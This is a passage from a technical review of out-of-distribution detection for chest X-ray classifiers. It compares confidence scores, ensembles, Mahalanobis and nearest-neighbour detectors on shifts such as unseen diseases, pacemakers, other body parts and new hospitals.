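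The distance score also needs adjusting when thresholds differ between findings. For a rare finding, the threshold may be 0.05, so a probability can be at most 0.05 below it but up to 0.95 above it. Dividing each distance by the largest possible distance on that side puts both sides on the same scale. Averaging the distances over 14 findings can hide a single doubtful one, while using only the smallest distance flags many films. If each finding were doubtful on 5% of films, independently of the others, about half of all films would have at least one doubtful finding.

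The maximum logit and JointEnergy both did well on photographs. Hendrycks and colleagues reported detection AUROCs of 0.91 and 0.90 for the maximum logit on two collections in which a picture can have several labels. Forcing a softmax onto the same outputs lowered the AUROC by 19.6 percentage points on one of them. On that collection, 43.5% of unfamiliar images passed as familiar with the maximum logit, compared with 33.5% with JointEnergy. ODIN performed almost exactly the same as the maximum logit in this comparison. With separate sigmoids, a higher temperature changes all the probabilities but not which image has the largest, so only ODIN's changes to the pixels could have made a difference.

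But these photographs are a poor guide to chest X-rays. Wang, Bocchieri and colleagues define an unfamiliar image as one that contains none of the known categories, and for one of their three collections they used a version without the untagged pictures. A normal chest film is equivalent to an untagged picture, and over half the films in the NIH collection carry none of the listed findings.

This matters when a classifier moves to another hospital. Suppose a detector based on JointEnergy flags the lowest-scoring 5% of Stanford studies, and all of these are normal. About 9% of Stanford studies have no finding, so the detector flags 56% of the normal ones. In Boston, normal studies make up 33% of the total. If they look exactly the same as Stanford's and the detector flags the same share of them, it will flag about 19% of all Boston studies, nearly four times the Stanford rate.

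A "no finding" output gives normal films a class on which they can score high. In *A knee cannot have lung disease*, Wollek, Willem and colleagues (2022) added this output to a DenseNet-121 trained on NIH films, but the maximum logit still detected X-rays of other body parts with an average AUROC of only 0.726, so the extra output is not enough by itself.

### Comparing several classifiers

A deep ensemble is a set of classifiers trained separately, usually on the same images. Each starts from different random weights and processes the images in a different order, so the trained networks differ somewhat. One can average their probabilities and apply any of the confidence scores to the average, or measure how much the members disagree. The computation grows with the number of members, since each must be trained and then run on every X-ray.

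Monte Carlo dropout imitates an ensemble with less computation. Dropout is a training technique that switches off some of the network's units at random at each step, so that the network doesn't depend too much on any of them. Normally all units are active after training. Monte Carlo dropout keeps switching units off at random while it runs the same film through the network many times, and uses the variation between runs in place of disagreement between ensemble members.

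Test-time augmentation runs the same classifier on several slightly altered copies of a film, for example shifted, rotated or cropped ones, and a large spread in the outputs counts as a warning. Wollek and colleagues ran their classifier on ten crops of each film and averaged the outputs to get a prediction, but the spread of the ten could also have served as a score. This spread measures sensitivity only to the chosen alterations, so a classifier can give stable outputs when a film shifts by a few pixels and still respond badly to a new scanner's contrast. The alterations must also make anatomical sense, since a mirrored chest film has the heart on the wrong side.

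Disagreement needs a definition that separates it from ordinary doubt. Baur, Samek and Ma (2025), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty and its Disentanglement in multi-label Chest X-Ray Classification*, use a standard one based on entropy. For a finding with probability p, the entropy in nats (the unit for natural logarithms) is

H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

It is zero if p is 0 or 1 and reaches its maximum, 0.693, at p = 0.5. For M members with probabilities p₁ to p_M and average p̄, the total uncertainty splits into two parts:

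H(p̄) = (1/M) Σ_m H(p_m) + disagreement

The first part is the members' average entropy, and the disagreement is whatever remains. Here are three cases with two members each.

| Members' probabilities | Total | Average entropy | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 and 0.05 | 0.693 | 0.199 | 0.495 |
| 0.95 and 0.95 | 0.199 | 0.199 | 0 |
| 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |

If two ensemble members assign a finding probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05, each is confident, but they disagree by about half a nat. Their disagreement is zero if both assign 0.95, even if both are wrong. It is also zero if both assign 0.50, although neither prediction indicates whether the finding is present.

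In theory, the average entropy should reflect aleatoric uncertainty, which is ambiguity in the film, such as a faint haze that might or might not be edema. The disagreement should reflect epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of relevant training data. If this held in practice, disagreement would be the natural score for detecting a new hospital, because ambiguous films from the training hospital wouldn't raise it.

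### What ensembles notice

Baur and colleagues tested 13 methods on chest X-rays from Boston, using two small networks of different types. To create unfamiliar images, they distorted some of the X-rays with noise, motion blur, darkened edges and masked patches until classification AUROC fell by about 20%. Detection AUROC ranged from 0.55 to 0.99 across methods. Deep ensembles exceeded 0.9 with both networks, as did shallow ensembles, which share most of a network and have several output layers. Each method's result is the best of three scores (total uncertainty, average entropy and disagreement), picked after testing all three, so the figures are somewhat inflated.

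This is good evidence that ensembles can detect damaged images, but much weaker evidence that they can detect films from new hospitals, which are usually of ordinary quality and differ in subtler ways.

The two kinds of uncertainty were also hard to separate. They rose and fell together for nearly every method, and for many methods the average entropy detected the distorted films at least as well as the disagreement did. Deep ensembles were among the exceptions, where disagreement did better on both networks. The scores were poor at predicting which findings the Boston labels marked as uncertain, with AUROCs mostly between 0.58 and 0.62. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, which tested methods on everyday photographs, also found none that separated the two properly. A high disagreement score is therefore weak evidence that a film comes from an unfamiliar source rather than just being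 hard to read.

Ensembles can also do badly even on images that have nothing to do with the chest. In *Evaluating and Boosting Uncertainty Quantification in Classification*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2019) trained four networks on NIH films and used their combined confidence to distinguish NIH films from cross-sectional scans of the retina, with an AUROC of 0.681. The same kind of ensemble trained on ordinary photographs had distinguished those photographs from pictures of house numbers with an AUROC of 0.978. The chest networks were small, but their lack of a softmax may matter more, because a classifier without one can be as confident that a retina shows no chest disease as it is about a normal chest.

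It is hard to find published detection AUROCs for an ensemble trained on one hospital's chest films and tested on another's. In *Enhancing Multi-Label Thoracic Disease Diagnosis with Deep Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Quantification*, Laksara and Thayasivam (2025) built a nine-member ensemble with several architectures, two training objectives and three random seeds, but trained and tested it only on NIH films. They acknowledge this and propose testing on Stanford and Boston films next. It is still unclear whether the ensemble's members would disagree more on another hospital's films.

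Laksara and Thayasivam chose an ensemble because Monte Carlo dropout had apparently failed. They report a calibration error of 0.76 for dropout, meaning its confidence was off by 76 percentage points on average. This is hard to reconcile with their other results. The Brier score (the mean squared error of the same probabilities) was 0.063, and if both measures define a prediction the same way, the calibration error cannot exceed the square root of that, 0.25. Classification AUROC was also only about 0.01 lower with dropout. The 0.76 more likely comes from how they calculated it than from dropout itself.

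### Diseases the classifier never learned

*Confidence-based Out-of-Distribution Detection* by Berger, Paschali and colleagues (2021) is the most direct comparison of these scores on chest X-rays. They trained classifiers on Stanford films, leaving out some findings, then tested whether the detectors flagged films that showed them. In the first setting, the classifier learned to distinguish cardiomegaly from pneumothorax, and the held-out finding was fracture, with 4,300 familiar and 7,200 unfamiliar test films. In the second, the classifier learned to distinguish lung opacity (any whitish area in the lung) from pleural effusion, and the held-out findings were fracture and pneumonia, with 6,000 familiar and 8,100 unfamiliar test films.

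Berger and colleagues used only films on which these labels didn't overlap, so each classifier could have a two-category softmax. This avoids the difficulty with normal films. They also tested the methods on photographs, using a classifier trained on ten kinds of object and animal (the CIFAR-10 dataset) and treating house numbers as the unfamiliar images. The comparison includes the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an image's features lie from those of the training images. The table gives the detection AUROCs, averaged over three training runs.

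| Method | House numbers, among photographs | First setting: fracture | Second setting: fracture or pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.939 | 0.678 | 0.458 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.945 | 0.696 | 0.519 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.960 | 0.704 | 0.445 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.984 | 0.580 | 0.526 |
| Mahalanobis distance, ensemble | 0.987 | 0.596 | 0.537 |
| ODIN | 0.964 | 0.841 | 0.862 |
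| ODIN, altered image only | 0.968 | 0.841 | 0.865 |
| ODIN, temperature only | 0.951 | 0.678 | 0.444 |

The methods' ranking on photographs did not carry over to chest X-rays. On photographs, all the methods did well and the Mahalanobis distance did best. On chest X-rays, the Mahalanobis distance did worse than the maximum softmax probability in the first setting and barely better than guessing in the second. Only ODIN worked reasonably well in both settings. The deep ensemble helped slightly in the first setting but did worse than guessing in the second, even though it classified the familiar films a little more accurately than a single network did.

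The scores below 0.5 in the second setting may be partly due to the choice of findings. Pneumonia usually shows up as an opacity, so a classifier that confidently reports "lung opacity" on a film showing pneumonia has given a reasonable answer. The test counts that confidence as a failure because the label "pneumonia" was new.

ODIN's advantage came entirely from altering the image. Berger and colleagues draw this conclusion from the results, but for temperature it also follows from the mathematics. With two categories, the maximum softmax probability is

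S_max = 1 / (1 + exp(−|f₁ − f₂| / T))

With two categories, confidence rises with the gap between the logits at any temperature, so changing T cannot change how the films rank. The detection AUROC should therefore stay the same, as it did in the first setting. The small difference in the second setting presumably comes from rounding or some other detail of the calculation. Temperature can matter with ten categories, and on photographs changing it raised the AUROC from 0.939 to 0.951.

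The temperature was still useful in practice. Altering the films pushed the classifier's confidence close to its maximum of 1 on all of them. The tiny differences that remained were enough for a good AUROC, but they would make it hard to set a working alarm threshold. A temperature of 5 spread the confidence values out again.

It is less clear what in the films affected ODIN's scores. Patients with fractures may differ from the others in more than the fracture itself. For example, a film taken after an accident is more likely to show the patient lying down. Berger and colleagues plotted the features with and without the alteration and found that it separated the two familiar categories more cleanly. This may explain why the alteration helped, but it doesn't identify which part of the image was responsible.

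This test measures how well a detector flags unseen diseases, not a new hospital. The familiar and unfamiliar films all come from the Stanford archive, and the same scanners and file processing could have produced both. A detector's result here therefore doesn't show how well it would detect a change of scanner.

In *Confidence—Uncertainty Boundary Calibration for Bayesian Deep Learning in Medical Image Analysis*, Xu, Arias-Londoño and Godino-Llorente (2026) found a similar advantage for scores based on the outputs. They used a Bayesian network, which has a range of plausible values for each weight instead of a single one, and passed each film through it 80 times with different weights, much as in Monte Carlo dropout. The network learned to distinguish pneumonia, COVID-19 and normal films, and the unfamiliar films showed five other kinds of finding, including pneumothorax and fibrosis. Confidence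 and entropy each gave a detection AUROC of 0.711, which rose to 0.722 for confidence and 0.745 for entropy after the temperature was adjusted. The Mahalanobis distance reached 0.612, and the best of its alternatives reached 0.650.

These figures are hard to interpret because the hospital and the diagnosis were linked in training. All the normal films came from NIH, while the pneumonia films came from Boston and Stanford. The unfamiliar films also came from NIH, so if the network had learned to treat NIH films as normal, it would have been wrongly confident about many of them. The AUROC could therefore be higher or lower without this link, and we can't infer much from it about how the scores would respond to a hospital that wasn't in the training data.

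### Do the members share blind spots?

Disagreement within an ensemble can reveal a shift only if the shift affects the members differently. Members trained on the same films will probably be affected in similar ways. If portable machines are associated with pneumonia in the training data, as Zech and colleagues found at Mount Sinai, training encourages every member to use that association. Different starting weights don't prevent this, and they don't correct consistent mistakes by the labelling program, because every member is trained to reproduce them.

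In a hypothetical example, two ensemble members assign logits of 1.5 and 2.5 to a film with an effusion at the training hospital, and a new scanner lowers both logits by the same amount.

| Drop in both logits | Members' probabilities | Total uncertainty | Average entropy | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.82 and 0.92 | 0.385 | 0.372 | 0.013 |
| 3 | 0.18 and 0.38 | 0.593 | 0.569 | 0.024 |
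| 5 | 0.03 and 0.08 | 0.206 | 0.200 | 0.006 |

With a drop of 3, both members miss the effusion at a threshold of 0.5, but their disagreement rises only to 0.024. This equals the average disagreement among Laksara and Thayasivam's nine members on familiar NIH films, so it would hardly stand out. Total uncertainty also rises, and that might raise an alarm. With a drop of 5, the ensemble misses the effusion with more confidence than it had when it was right, and every score in the table is consistent with an easier film than before. Adding more members that respond in the same way would not reveal this silent failure.

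Some indirect evidence suggests that real ensemble members agree on difficult material. In Laksara and Thayasivam's ensemble, disagreement made up only about 7% of total uncertainty, and it was second lowest for infiltration, the finding on which the ensemble had its lowest AUROC (0.708). They conclude that the ensemble has learned nearly all it can and that the remaining uncertainty comes from noise in the data. That may be right, because "infiltration" is a vague term and the labels are unreliable. But members that had all learned the same faulty labelling would also agree, and these results can't distinguish the two explanations.

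Averaging different architectures also improves accuracy only slightly. Seelaboyina and Khan (2026), in *Is a CNN–Transformer Ensemble Worth It…?*, combined five architectures trained on NIH films and reached a classification AUROC of 0.814, compared with 0.808 for the best single model. Averaging should have cancelled more errors if the models' errors were largely independent. However, errors in the test labels also limit the possible gain, and one of the five models had failed to train properly.

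The results from other hospitals are more encouraging for ensembles in one respect. Among Rafferty and Rajan's Boston-trained networks, one ranked the Alicante films well and another no better than chance. These two must have given different outputs on many of the films, so an ensemble containing both would have shown plenty of disagreement. At Stanford, however, all seven networks were close to chance. Disagreement could reveal this failure only if the networks failed in different ways. Their AUROCs can't show whether they did, and finding out would require comparing their probabilities film by film.

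## How do feature-distance detectors work, and what do they notice?

A feature-distance detector measures how far a film's features lie from those of the training films. A knee film and a normal chest film may have different features even when they produce the same logits. In a typical classifier, each logit is a weighted sum of the features plus a constant, so with 1,000 features and 14 findings, the features can change in at least 986 independent directions without changing any logit.

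### The Mahalanobis detector, step by step

The most common version comes from Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*. It needs no change to the trained classifier and has four steps:

1. Run every training film through the classifier and record its features, f.
2. Average the features of the films in each class c to get the class mean, μ_c.
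3. Subtract from each film's features the mean of its own class, and calculate one covariance matrix, Σ, from what remains. This matrix contains the variance of each feature and how strongly each pair of features varies together.
4. For a new film, calculate the squared Mahalanobis distance to every class mean and keep the smallest:

score = min over c of (f − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ_c)

Without the subtraction in the third step, the covariance would include the gaps between classes, so a film lying in one of those gaps would seem less unusual than it is. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) points out that the shared covariance is a weighted average of the classes' own covariances, which differs from the covariance of the whole dataset.

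This invented example has two features and two classes. The mean is (0, 0) for films without effusion and (5, 1) for films with it. Within each class, each feature has a variance of 1, and the correlation between them is 0.9. If a film differs from a class mean by (a, b), its squared distance from that mean is (a² + b² − 1.8ab) / 0.19.

| Film | Features | Ordinary distance to nearest mean | Squared Mahalanobis distance, no effusion | Squared Mahalanobis distance, effusion | Score |
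|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 2) | 2.83 | 4.2 | 81.1 | 4.2 |
| B | (1, −1) | 1.41 | 20.0 | 29.5 | 20.0 |

Film B is half as far from the nearest mean as film A, but its score is almost five times as high because it breaks a pattern in the training films, where the two features rise and fall together. The variance is 1.9 in the direction in which both features rise, where film A lies, and only 0.1 at right angles to it, where film B lies. Using the inverse covariance means dividing the squared distance in each direction by the variance there, which gives 8/1.9 = 4.2 for A and 2/0.1 = 20 for B. If the features were normally distributed, 12% of films without effusion would score higher than A, but only about one in 22,000 would score higher than B.

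Lee and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect real features to be normally distributed. A classifier that assumes normal classes with a shared covariance produces probabilities of the same form as a softmax classifier. But other distributions can lead to the same softmax, so this suggests that the features are normal without proving it. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) ran a statistical test on the features of a classifier for photographs and found that no class passed as normal. With thousands of images, however, such a test also rejects normality because of small departures that might do little harm.

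Much of the method's reputation comes from two refinements that Lee and colleagues added. One changes the pixels slightly to bring the image closer to its nearest class mean, much as ODIN changes them to raise the classifier's confidence. The other takes a weighted sum of distances from several layers of the network. Lee and colleagues tested the method on a classifier for ten kinds of object and animal, with pictures of house numbers as the unfamiliar images and a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar ones. The basic score caught 55% of the house numbers, ODIN caught 87%, and the version with both refinements caught 96%.

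### When findings overlap

These steps assume that every film belongs to exactly one class, which is often untrue of chest X-rays. Suppose that effusion moves the average film to (3, 0) and edema moves it to (0, 3), and that the two features are uncorrelated, each with a variance of 1. A film with both findings might lie at (3, 3), at a squared distance of 9 from each mean. Only about 1% of films with effusion alone would lie that far out, so the detector would treat a common combination as an anomaly. Giving each combination its own mean would be impractical because 14 findings that can occur together allow 16,384 combinations, and most would have too few films to average.

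A simple compromise is to keep one mean per finding and include each film in the mean for every finding it shows. Wang, Bocchieri and colleagues warn that normal distributions for separate classes may be a poor fit when labels overlap. On their three collections of photographs, however, the Mahalanobis detector had AUROCs between 0.84 and 0.89, about the same as the maximum logit. It did slightly worse when they added up the distances to all the means instead of taking the smallest. Wollek and colleagues tried the detector on their chest classifier, and it detected other body parts with an average AUROC of 0.982, far above the maximum logit's. Overlapping findings therefore don't prevent it from detecting a far shift.

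The other option is to ignore the findings and use a single mean and covariance for all training films. *FRODO* (Çallı, Murphy and colleagues, 2019) did this with a network trained to recognise emphysema on NIH films. *AT-CXR* (2025), a system for sorting chest films by urgency, also uses a single distribution, but of hand-designed image measurements instead of network features. A single distribution does not depend on the labelling rules, but it treats differences between diseases as ordinary variation, so a shift in the same direction as a disease is harder to detect.

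Features can overlap even when the labels don't. Berger and colleagues chose their Stanford films to avoid overlapping labels, but the Mahalanobis detector still did poorly on them, with an AUROC of 0.602. They first suspected the size of the layer, which had 401,408 values, about ten times as many as in their test on photographs, but reducing the number lowered the AUROC to between 0.545 and 0.563. A plot of the features suggested a simpler explanation: the two familiar groups were poorly separated, and the films with fractures lay among them, where no measure of distance would flag them.

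### Nearest neighbours

Sun and colleagues avoid assuming normality by measuring the distance to individual training images. They scale each image's feature vector to length 1 and store the results. A new image's score is its distance to the k-th nearest stored image.

A nearest-neighbour detector differs most from the Mahalanobis detector when a class has more than one cluster. For example, a feature might be about −3 on films of standing patients and about +3 on bedside films, with few values in between. The mean is near 0, so a film with a value of 0 gets a very low Mahalanobis score, although hardly any training film resembles it. Its nearest-neighbour score is high because the closest training films are about 3 units away, much farther than the spacing within either cluster.

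A nearest-neighbour detector also needs no classes, so a film with effusion and edema can match other films with both. But if k is 50 and the training set has only 20 films with some rare combination, the 50th neighbour must have a different combination, and the detector may raise a false alarm. A small k avoids this but makes the score sensitive to a few odd or mislabelled training films. Sun and colleagues tried values from 1 to 5,000 and chose 50 for a dataset with ten classes and 200 for one with a hundred.

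In tests on photographs, this method misclassified an average of 29% of unfamiliar images as familiar across five test sets, compared with 38% for the Mahalanobis distance. The Mahalanobis distance did much better on house numbers (9% against 28%) but much worse on photographs of places (84% against 48%), so neither method is a safe default on this evidence.

Dividing by the length could hide some differences between scanners. The features (3, 4) and (1.5, 2) both become (0.6, 0.8), so if a low-contrast scanner halved every feature, the detector would miss the change. Real scanners are unlikely to have such a uniform effect, but any part of the change that only shortens the feature vector is still lost. The same applies to Mahalanobis++, which *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) defines as the Mahalanobis score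 calculated on features of length 1.

### A binary classifier trained on example outliers

If a hospital can collect examples of the images it wants to reject, it can train a second, much smaller classifier to recognise them. Cao, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *A Benchmark of Medical Out of Distribution Detection*, did this with logistic regression on the features from the next-to-last layer:

probability of an outlier = σ(w · f + b)

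Here w contains one weight per feature, b is a constant, and σ is the sigmoid function. Training adjusts w and b to separate familiar films from the example outliers.

Cao and colleagues tested this binary classifier on kinds of outlier it had not been trained on, because testing on the same kinds would have made it look far too good. They sorted images unrelated to chest films into 14 groups, such as photographs, handwritten digits or X-rays of a particular body part, then trained on three groups and tested on the others. For chest films with the wrong view or patient group, they trained on one of four types, such as side views or children's films, and tested on the other three. The classifier had the best average accuracy of the methods they compared, though not on diseases missing from the training data. They suspect that the variety of the training examples helped.

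The score measures change only along w, so a new scanner can shift the features by any amount at right angles to w without changing the score. Training the detector on knee X-rays and side views may do little to help it detect how a different make of machine changes a frontal chest film. Films from other hospitals would be the natural training examples, but the next hospital could still differ in a new way.

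### What each detector needs

| Detector | What it stores | Example outliers | Choices to make |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | Class means and one covariance matrix | Not in the basic version | Layer; shared or separate covariances |
| Nearest neighbour | Features of the training films, or a sample of them | No | Layer; k; how many films to store |
| Binary classifier | One weight per feature and a constant | Yes | Layer; which outliers to collect |

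The covariance matrix has a million entries for 1,000 features, but *TrustMix* (2026) notes that its size doesn't grow with the number of training images and that it needs to be inverted only once. A reliable estimate requires many more training images than features. With too few images, the estimated variance in some directions is close to zero, and dividing by it turns trivial differences into huge distances.

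Nearest-neighbour detectors don't need to invert a matrix, and Sun and colleagues report that fast search software takes only milliseconds even with billions of stored images. But every hospital that uses such a detector needs a copy of data derived from patients, which Cao and colleagues regard as a problem where privacy matters or memory is limited.

Setting a threshold for either distance detector requires only familiar films. The threshold is the score that 95% of those films fall below, which gives a false-alarm rate of about 5%. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) describes this procedure for nearest neighbours, using the stored reference images. Held-out films are a better choice if the stored images were also used to train the network, because the network has adapted to those images and new ones may lie slightly further away.

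The number of held-out films matters too. *Hybrid ConvNeXtV2–ViT Architecture with Ontology-Driven Explainability and Out-of-Distribution Awareness* uses 400 familiar films to set thresholds for a chest X-ray system. With a target false-alarm rate of 5%, only 20 of those films would lie beyond the threshold, so the actual rate could easily be from 3% to 7%.

Setting a binary classifier's threshold requires outliers as well as familiar films, and the best value depends on which outliers are used. Choosing a layer poses the same problem for all three detectors. A layer that works well for one kind of shift may work poorly for another, and this can't be checked directly without examples of the shift.

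### Pacemakers, an unseen sex and the choice of layer

The most detailed study of network layers on chest X-rays is Anthony and Kamnitsas (2023), *On the use of Mahalanobis distance for out-of-distribution detection with neural networks*. They sorted half of Stanford's frontal films by hand into those with no support device, any device (such as a catheter), or a definite pacemaker, and unclear cases. They then trained classifiers for pleural effusion in two settings. In the first, the training films had no support devices and the unfamiliar films showed pacemakers. In the second, none of the films had devices, but the training films came only from men and the unfamiliar films came from women.

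Anthony and Kamnitsas calculated a Mahalanobis score after every operation in the network. Each operation produces a stack of maps, grids of numbers that indicate where in the film some pattern occurs. They averaged each map to get one feature. They used a separate covariance for each class and repeated each experiment five times, holding out a different fifth of the familiar films for testing each time.

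The table gives the average detection AUROCs for two network designs, ResNet18 and VGG16. Each network has four branches, which are groups of successive layers that work at the same image resolution.

| Detector | Pacemaker, ResNet18 | Pacemaker, VGG16 | Unseen sex, ResNet18 | Unseen sex, VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.584 | 0.583 | 0.570 | 0.566 |
| Deep ensemble of three | 0.597 | 0.600 | 0.583 | 0.577 |
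| ODIN, tuned on the outliers | 0.661 | 0.703 | 0.604 | 0.644 |
| Mahalanobis, last hidden layer | 0.571 | 0.558 | 0.556 | 0.552 |
| Mahalanobis, sum over layers | 0.645 | 0.660 | 0.643 | 0.630 |
| The same without the last hidden layer | 0.714 | 0.674 | 0.703 | 0.667 |
| Mahalanobis, best single layer | 0.751 | 0.764 | 0.722 | 0.763 |
| Mahalanobis, best branch | 0.761 | 0.750 | 0.708 | 0.747 |

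The Mahalanobis detector did slightly worse than the maximum softmax probability at the last hidden layer, where researchers usually apply it, but at its best layer it beat every method based on the outputs. The last layer probably does worse because training pushes it to keep whatever helps to recognise an effusion and discard the rest, including most traces of a pacemaker. When the distances from different layers were added together, leaving out the last layer's raised the AUROC in all four columns.

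These results also suggest that feature-distance detectors can miss obvious differences. Anyone can find a pacemaker on a film within seconds, but if the scores of familiar and unfamiliar films were both normally distributed with equal spread, an AUROC of 0.76 would mean catching only about a quarter of the pacemaker films at a false-alarm rate of 5%. Averaging the maps may be part of the reason, because a small device changes only a small part of each map and so barely affects its average. Some of the 0.76 may also come from anatomy rather than the device, because people with pacemakers have heart disease and may have larger hearts.

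The best layer differed between the two shifts. In ResNet18, pacemakers were easiest to detect after the 51st operation and the unseen sex after the 44th. The contrast was clearer when Anthony and Kamnitsas added artificial marks, either a grey square or a white ring, to films showing cardiomegaly or pneumothorax. Detection peaked at different depths for the two shapes, with squares easiest to detect in the early layers. When they tuned a weighted sum over layers to detect one shape, detection of the other got worse. Early layers respond to small local patterns and later ones to larger structures, so it makes sense that no single layer suited every kind of change.

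For the two real shifts, though, the case against a single layer is weaker than it sounds, because choosing the last branch would have sacrificed little performance. In VGG16, the best layers were the 40th and 43rd operations, both in that branch. In ResNet18, when the calculation used only ReLU operations (which set negative values to zero), the last branch gave an AUROC of 0.762 for pacemakers and 0.702 for the unseen sex, the latter 0.016 below the best branch. It is harder to know this in advance, because Anthony and Kamnitsas could identify the best layer or branch only by testing on the outliers.

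They solved this by running four detectors, one per branch, and flagging a film if any detector's score exceeded its threshold. Each detector standardises the distances from its layers, by subtracting the average for training films and dividing by the standard deviation, and then adds them up. For a network trained on men's films without devices, they searched for the four thresholds that gave the highest balanced accuracy on pacemaker films and women's films together. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of familiar films accepted and the share of unfamiliar films flagged. It reached 71.4%, compared with 68.1% for a single sum over layers with weights optimised for the task.

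That 71.4% is an upper bound, as Anthony and Kamnitsas acknowledge, because they set the thresholds using the same kinds of outlier they wanted to detect. Without outliers, one would have to set each threshold from familiar films, and false alarms would add up across the detectors. Four independent detectors that each flag 5% of familiar films would together flag 18.5%. To keep the total at 5%, each could flag only about 1.3%, which would make all four less sensitive. Real branches respond to some of the same features, so they would lose less sensitivity than this.

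### Distance compared with confidence

In *Evaluating Reliability in Medical DNNs* (2024), Anthony and Kamnitsas compared 16 detectors on two tasks, detecting unfamiliar images and detecting wrong diagnoses. They used skin photographs and breast ultrasound images, not chest X-rays. The unfamiliar images contained rulers or written annotations, which the training images lacked. The Mahalanobis distance from an early layer detected these images with AUROCs of 0.73 to 0.77, while the maximum softmax probability was close to chance, at 0.49 to 0.56. The softmax probability was better at detecting wrong diagnoses in all four comparisons, with AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.66, compared with 0.52 to 0.62 for the distance.

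To find out why confidence scores failed to flag the rulers and annotations, the researchers edited these objects out of all 478 affected images, filling the gaps with nearby pixels, and ran the classifier again. In some cases the object had made the classifier more confident, whereas detection by confidence score relies on unusual images making it less confident. Some diagnoses were correct only with the object present. Such a diagnosis would count as a success under a confidence score, even though it depended on something irrelevant to the disease.

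Anthony and Kamnitsas suggest first removing unfamiliar images by their distance score, then doubtful ones by their confidence score. The remaining diagnoses were more accurate and fewer depended on the added objects, but the system rejected more images. The test sets were small, with only about 55 familiar ultrasound images, so the figures could easily change with other data.

### Adult and children's films

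Di Salvo, Doerrich and Ledig (2026), in *MaRS*, combine the Mahalanobis distance with an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then tries to rebuild it. They start with a general-purpose image network, which turns each image into 384 features. The autoencoder learns to squeeze the features of familiar images into 128 numbers and reconstruct them. For a new image with features z and reconstruction ẑ, the error is r = z − ẑ, and the score is

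rᵀ Σ⁻¹ r

where Σ is the covariance of the errors on familiar images. Some features are always hard to reconstruct, so a large error there means little. An equally large error in a direction where familiar images hardly vary counts for much more, just as with film B in the example above. The method needs no diagnoses at any stage, which removes the problem of overlapping findings.

For chest X-rays, they treated adult films as familiar and children's films as unfamiliar. They also tested the detectors on microscope slides of tumours. *OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025) had grouped these slides so that one set differed from the training images mainly in the scanner. The table gives detection AUROCs for both tests.

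| Detector | Adult and children's chest films | Slides from a different scanner |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.716 | 0.467 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.906 | 0.909 |
| Autoencoder error without the covariance | 0.927 | 0.865 |
| Mahalanobis++ | 0.931 | 0.926 |
| MaRS | 0.940 | 0.934 |

All the feature-based detectors did well on the chest films, with only small differences between them. MaRS beat Mahalanobis++ by 0.009. Di Salvo and colleagues report a statistically significant advantage, but their test pooled five comparisons, only one of which used chest X-rays. The difference was clearer with larger image networks. Doubling the number of features to 768 generally made Mahalanobis++ worse, probably because a larger covariance matrix is harder to estimate, while MaRS still performed well.

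It is less clear what the detectors responded to in the children's films. A child's chest has different proportions from an adult's, but the two sets of films also come from separate collections, so they differ in hospital, equipment and image file preparation as well as patient age. Any of these differences could produce an AUROC of 0.94. Separating their effects would require adult and children's films from the same machines, or adult films from both hospitals prepared in the same way.

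The slides provide better evidence that features can reveal a change of scanner, since the scanner was the main difference and the softmax probability did not detect it at all. But stained slides are in colour, which scanners can reproduce differently, whereas chest films are greyscale. The features in both tests also came from a general-purpose network, not a diagnostic classifier. Such a network may pick up differences that a chest classifier has learned to ignore, so an alarm from it does not necessarily mean that the classifier's own features or diagnoses have changed.

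## Is a new hospital detected as readily as a wrong kind of image?

On the available evidence, a new hospital is probably harder to detect than a wrong kind of image. The best detectors separate chest films from X-rays of other body parts almost perfectly, and they do nearly as well with side views. Few published figures cover ordinary chest films from another hospital. In the clearest of them, a detector trained on NIH films flagged 85% of the films from Alicante, but it also flagged 17% of the NIH films.

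### Other body parts

Wollek and colleagues tested detectors on their NIH-trained classifier with three collections of X-rays that a chest classifier should never receive: one of many parts of the body, one of the bones of the arm and hand, and one of children's hands. They took 3,860 test images from each and averaged the results.

| Detector | Average detection AUROC |
|---|---|
| None | 0.5 |
| Confidence of a classifier also trained to recognise rotated and shifted images | 0.476 |
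| Energy, calculated finding by finding | 0.724 |
| Maximum logit | 0.726 |
| In-distribution voting, trained with photographs | 0.913 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.982 |
| In-distribution voting, trained with photographs and X-rays | 0.999 |

The AUROC in the first row is 0.5 by definition, because a system without a detector accepts every image, which is equivalent to giving them all the same score.

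In-distribution voting is Wollek and colleagues' own method. They add unsuitable images to the classifier's training data and train it to give these a low probability on all 15 outputs, including "no finding". The system accepts an image only if at least one output exceeds its threshold. A normal chest film passes because its "no finding" output is high, whereas a knee film should have no high output. The 0.999 slightly overstates the method's performance, because the X-rays added in training came from one of the three test collections. When the only unsuitable images used in training were photographs, the method did worse than the Mahalanobis distance, which doesn't need unsuitable images.

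Results are mixed even on this easy task. Karimi, Farnia and Bae (2025), in *Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Shifts in Chest X-ray Imaging*, cite an earlier AUROC of only 0.807 for the Mahalanobis distance on the collection of mixed body parts, so how well this method works must depend partly on the classifier and the settings.

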